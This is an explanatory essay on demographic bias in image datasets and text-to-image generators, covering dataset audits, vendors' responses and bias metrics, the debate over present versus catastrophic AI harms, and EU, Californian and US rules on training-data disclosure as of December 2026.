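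The developers' defence is strongest when a model's output is close to real statistics and the user wanted an accurate picture. Critics and developers then disagree about which proportions the model should aim for, and auditing cannot settle that.

### Who finds the harm

Outsiders discovered many of the best-known cases. A user found the "gorillas" label in Google Photos, two researchers found the slurs in Tiny Images 14 years after its creation, and people trying out LAION-400M's search page found the pornography. Outsiders still find such problems, though a recent case involved text rather than pictures. Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026) reports that accusations of racial bias spread widely in French media in August 2026 because Google's AI search tool gave very different advice depending on the nationality in a question.

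Auditing image datasets can be unpleasant and poorly rewarded. Birhane and colleagues describe nausea and headaches while going through LAION-400M, and they worked away from their offices so that coworkers would not see the pictures. They also say that such audits attract a lot of hostile criticism from other AI researchers, which discourages people from doing more.

Some developers did check for stereotypes. The ImageNet team began its own review a year before Crawford and Paglen's exhibition, though nine years after releasing the dataset. OpenAI tested CLIP for racist labels and published the results. When it introduced DALL·E 2 in April 2022, its own documentation included examples of stereotyped images. According to Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist*, these included white-looking men in suits for "CEO" and women for "nurse" and "personal assistant". OpenAI had noticed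 the problem, so the fair question is whether it should have released the model anyway.

LAION's defenders can also say that its openness made the audits possible. Outsiders could not have counted the sexual captions for "Latina" in OpenAI's private collection. Birhane and colleagues, who are among LAION's harshest critics, agree, and commend the release for letting outsiders see the kind of data that large companies keep private. Openness doesn't excuse the contents, though, since a dataset can be open to qualified auditors without being open to everyone.

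### What made developers act

LAION-5B was public for more than a year and a half before its makers withdrew it. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched the dataset's links for child sexual abuse material, partly by comparing digital fingerprints of the pictures with those of known abuse images so that nobody had to view them. Thiel found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

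LAION took the dataset offline in December 2023. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion image-caption pairs, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection groups and Stanford. One version also leaves out most other sexually explicit pictures. Filtering the pictures would probably leave most of the hateful captions in, so neither version fixes the stereotypes.

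The 2021 audit had already reported pictures of rape, and the 2023 audit had reported hateful captions, but neither led LAION to withdraw the data. Possessing child abuse images is a crime in most countries, whatever the purpose, while a racist caption on a web page is usually legal.

Public embarrassment can work too, at least on companies with customers. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the three companies that "Gender Shades" had named in 2018 for misclassifying women with darker skin. They also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

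| Company | First audit | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months. When retested, they were compared with Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named and whose error rates were close to those the named companies had before the audit. This suggests that being named prompted the three companies to improve. It isn't proof, because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos had scored earlier, and the auditors did not choose the companies at random. The retest also used the same photographs, so a company could have improved on those pictures more than on faces in general.

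Critics can pressure companies unusually easily over wrong gender labels, because the right answer is known, each company gets one score, and a competitor can advertise a better one. But an audit of a text-to-image model has to choose a baseline for comparison, and a company that dislikes the result can dispute that choice.

The other cases differ in how fast the developer moved and in what it gave up.

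| Case | What came before | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Google Photos, 2015 | One user's public complaint | Apologised and blocked the label |
| ImageNet, 2019 | The team's own review, then publicity | Removed most categories of people |
| Tiny Images, 2020 | An outside audit | Withdrew the dataset |
| DALL·E 2, 2022 | The company's own tests and users' reports | Added variety to the people shown |
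| Gemini, 2024 | Widely shared pictures and public complaints | Paused pictures of people |

Google acted fastest when a single picture was enough to embarrass it. If a generator shows pilots as men 98% of the time, no single picture is embarrassing, because one male pilot looks ordinary. The cases in the table also became well known because someone acted, so the table can't show how often developers ignored complaints.

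### Keeping the data secret

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, call for regulation that makes companies document and disclose their training data. "Stochastic Parrots" is the informal name of their 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text.

The companies publish very short descriptions of their training data. In 2023, OpenAI said DALL·E 3's data came from publicly available and licensed sources. For the models behind ChatGPT Images 2.5, it lists public information from the internet, material from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) describes the training dataset only as large and comprising "images, text, and associated annotations". It gives more detail about processing. Google removed AI-generated images, partly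 to keep those images' biases out, and had its Gemini models write new captions. Outsiders cannot check whether those captions leave out the word "white", as BLIP's did.

Companies have commercial reasons for keeping training data secret. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over a law that requires disclosure of training data, arguing that it forces companies to give away trade secrets. A list of sources could help competitors, as well as copyright holders who want to sue. These reasons are much less convincing for withholding a summary of who appears in the data. A company could publish the share of women among its pictures of "doctor", or let an auditor run Girrbach and colleagues' tests inside its own data centre, without revealing any web addresses.

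Publishing a dataset currently exposes its developer to criticism that a developer can avoid by keeping the data private. LAION published its links, and outsiders found abuse images there. A company with similar pictures in a private collection would face no such report. Anyone who measures carelessness by the number of known problems will therefore judge the open dataset too harshly.

### The outside testers of DALL·E 2

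In February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL·E 2, a practice known as red teaming. One of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). OpenAI did so, at first giving access to about 400 people, including employees, board members, academics and artists, and barring them from commercial use. In May, WIRED reported that some of the testers had wanted OpenAI to go further and release the model without the ability to generate faces.

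OpenAI partly addressed the criticism. In its *DALL·E 2 update* in May, it said it had asked early users to report problems and not to share realistic pictures with faces, and that it planned to admit up to 1,000 more people a week. Users had flagged fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or shared images, and reviewers had confirmed policy violations in about 30% of those flagged. This low rate is little evidence about stereotypes, since a picture of a male lawyer doesn't violate any policy.

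The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* reports that people could share realistic faces by late June. In July, OpenAI introduced its technique for showing more varied people and invited many more users. The company did follow its testers' advice on access at first, but it relaxed the limits within five months.

Miles Brundage, then head of policy research at OpenAI, gave Vox two reasons for releasing models with known biases. He said that a limited release teaches researchers about problems in real use: "There's a lot you can't predict". He also said that some researchers were keen to release DALL·E 2 because others were catching up. A year earlier, Sandhini Agarwal, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the CLIP tests, had told Vox that the practice of testing a model for bias while customers were already using it, as happened with the text generator GPT-3, should perhaps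 change.

The argument that developers learn from public use has some support. OpenAI says early users' reports of biased images helped it design and test the July fix. But its own documentation had already shown male lawyers in April, so it did not need the public to discover those. It did lack an agreed way to measure the problem. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford, told Vox that the industry had no standard metrics for bias, let alone solutions.

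The fix also did less than its twelvefold improvement suggested. In Luccioni and colleagues' 2023 audit, DALL·E 2 still showed very few women, even in jobs that women and men hold about equally. MIT Technology Review's *See how biased AI image models are for yourself* reported that tools Hugging Face released for browsing such pictures showed how limited OpenAI's and Stability AI's fixes were. One of those fixes blocked prompts that seemed likely to produce offensive images, which doesn't change the results of a harmless prompt such as "a lawyer".

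Fixing problems after release is most convincing when the harm is small and reversible and someone measures whether the fix worked. A company can change a default within days, but it can't take back pictures that people have already published or copies of a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Asking for something else

OpenAI responds to complaints about its defaults in its March 2025 card, pointing out that users can name the attributes they want in the prompt or change their personalisation settings. It also says there is no single correct balance.

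Specifying a person's traits in the prompt usually works for simple requests, as Seshadri and colleagues found when they stated a gender in prompts to Stable Diffusion. It works less well when the request contradicts a stereotype, as with requests to Qwen-Image for a woman mover and to DALL·E for a disabled woman leading a meeting. The user also has to notice the skew, and someone who asks for one picture of an engineer and gets a man has no reason to suspect that the next 19 would be men too.

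It also doesn't help people who see the picture but didn't write the prompt. A company that relies on this answer should at least test whether the model follows such requests for every group. The March 2025 card describes that as an aim but gives no results.

### Present harm and future catastrophe

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter, excerpted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), asks whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". By the time the critics replied, more than 2,000 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

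The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", but within days Gebru and her three co-authors objected that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms". They listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the concentration of power, and synthetic media that reproduce systems of oppression, a category that includes stereotyped pictures. They blamed this neglect on longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should be a leading moral priority. Margaret Mitchell, one of the co-authors, told Reuters that "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

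Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. Concern about catastrophe doesn't depend on longtermism, since someone who expects one within 20 years can worry about people alive today. Gebru and colleagues supported the letter's proposal for marking synthetic media, and they also agreed with the letter that unelected technology executives should not make these decisions alone.

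Experiments can partly test whether concern about catastrophic AI risks crowds out concern about present harms such as bias. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still worried them more.

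Those experiments measured public opinion, but Gebru and colleagues' complaint is also about money, laws and the attention of company staff, which are more limited than people's capacity to worry. OpenAI's system cards for its image models offer one small piece of evidence. The 2025 card includes a bias test. The two 2026 cards have none, and both add sections on whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI had a bioweapons expert examine pictures and built a set of 772 images to test its monitor (OpenAI, *System Card*, 2026).

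The disappearance of the demographic figures fits the charge of displacement but doesn't establish it. Most of the other tests in the 2026 cards concern present harms, such as sexual images, self-harm and hate. OpenAI has not explained the omission. It may have run the tests without publishing the results, perhaps because releasing figures on race had become politically awkward after Gemini.

### What the bias tests measure

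OpenAI's March 2025 card is the most detailed of these documents. It gives the shares of men and white people, along with two measures of how much the pictures vary for a single prompt. The simpler measure is the percentage of prompts that produced more than one gender, race or skin tone in 20 tries. For pictures of individuals, the percentage for race rose from 52% with DALL·E 3 to 85% with GPT-4o, and the percentage for skin tone rose from 61% to 96%.

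These figures are generous, because a prompt counts as varied if just one of its 20 pictures differs, such as one Black doctor among 19 white doctors.

The second measure is Shannon entropy, which also takes the proportions into account. For two genders it is

entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of men. It is 1 for an even split and 0 if everyone has the same gender. For 19 men and one woman it is 0.29. OpenAI reports 0.17 for DALL·E 3 and 0.27 for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's typical prompt was about as varied as those 19 men and one woman.

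GPT-4o's overall share of 79% men would give an entropy of 0.74. The reported figure is so much lower that OpenAI must have calculated entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results. The gap shows how an overall share can hide stereotypes. If a model makes every doctor a man and every nurse a woman, the total can be balanced even though the entropy for each prompt is 0.

Of the people GPT-4o depicted, 59% had light skin, 29% medium, 12% dark and 0% very dark. DALL·E 3's figures were 90%, 10%, 0% and 0%. GPT-4o, the newer model, showed a clearly wider range of skin tones, but it almost never showed anyone with very dark skin.

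The bias section gives neither the number of prompts nor the error rate for the automatic labels. It covers only who appears in the images and whether historical figures look right. It does not test whether the model shows African houses as run-down, sexualises Latina women or makes Black girls look older than their age.

### What the latest documents leave out

In the September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI carefully examines different questions. It tested two versions of the model with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and checked whether the differences from the previous model were statistically significant. Unsafe pictures reached the user for 1.09% of the prompts with one version and 1.41% with the other, compared with 1.64% for ChatGPT Images 2.0. In the hate category, the rate was 0.36% for all three.

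A system that checks one picture at a time will miss stereotypes that appear only across many pictures, even if it works perfectly. For example, if a user asks for "a criminal" and gets a Black man every time, the request is allowed and no single picture breaks a rule against hate.

| Model and date of document | Who appears by default | Other relevant content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o images, March 2025 | Results for gender, race and skin tone | Test of historical prompts |
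| OpenAI, ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 | No results | Tests of blocking |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Images 2.5, September 2026 | No results | Tests of blocking, including hate |
| Google, Imagen 4, May 2025 | "Representation" evaluated, no results | Over-sexualisation "similar to or better than" Imagen 3 |
| Google, Nano Banana 2, February 2026 | No results | Ratings of picture quality |
| Black Forest Labs, FLUX.1-dev, 2024 | No results | Warning that it may amplify societal biases |

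Google's *Imagen 3* (2024), the technical report for an earlier model, discusses representation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for Nano Banana 2 under its technical name, scores the model against its rivals on visual quality, infographics and several kinds of editing. It lists known limitations such as blurry small text and confusion between left and right, but not stereotypes. For further details on safety and training data, it refers readers to the card for the underlying language model, Gemini 3 Flash. Google DeepMind says it evaluates Nano Banana 2 for representation, so it presumably has unpublished results.

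Google introduced Nano Banana 3, the successor to its Nano Banana 2 image model, on 8 December 2026. *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images* (Alessio and Segaran, 2026) presents it as Google's most precise image model, with transparent backgrounds and characters that stay consistent.

Midjourney and xAI do not appear to have published any comparable test of the kinds of people their image generators depict. Black Forest Labs' one-sentence warning is honest but gives buyers nothing to compare. Anyone choosing between these products in December 2026 therefore has to rely on outside audits, most of which cover older models.

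### The law in December 2026

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission indicated in July 2025 guidelines that a text-to-image model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations. Makers of open models must publish the summary too.

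Under the Commission's template, developers list the main public datasets they used and the most heavily used web domains, normally the top 10% by amount of content. The duty to publish this summary began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duty began. A summary could show that a model was trained on LAION or on data from a large shopping site, but it doesn't have to include how often women appear or which words the captions use for them.

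Under Article 10 of the EU AI Act, developers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or harm fundamental rights, and take steps to prevent them. This requirement covers only "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants. It would apply to a program that used CLIP to screen applicants' photographs, but not to an ordinary image generator. It was originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

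California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and explicitly covers systems that generate images. Developers must post a high-level summary of the training data for any system available to Californians that was released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. The summary must give the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, the kinds of data, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. It must also describe any cleaning of the data and the reasons for it. This could reveal some filtering, but the law doesn't require developers to test for stereotypes or provide a breakdown of the people in the pictures.

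President Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires US federal agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into the output unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to avoid. It also uses Gemini's failure as an example, describing a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers.

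The order sets conditions for government purchases and doesn't restrict what companies offer to the public. It defines large language models as models that produce natural-language responses, which seems to exclude programs that only make pictures. A chatbot that also makes pictures is covered, at least for its text. A company selling such a chatbot to the government would take a risk by secretly adding "a South Asian woman" to a request for a picture of a firefighter. Showing the user the rewritten prompt would be safer, and the order lets vendors meet the rule on ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as their system prompts and evaluations.
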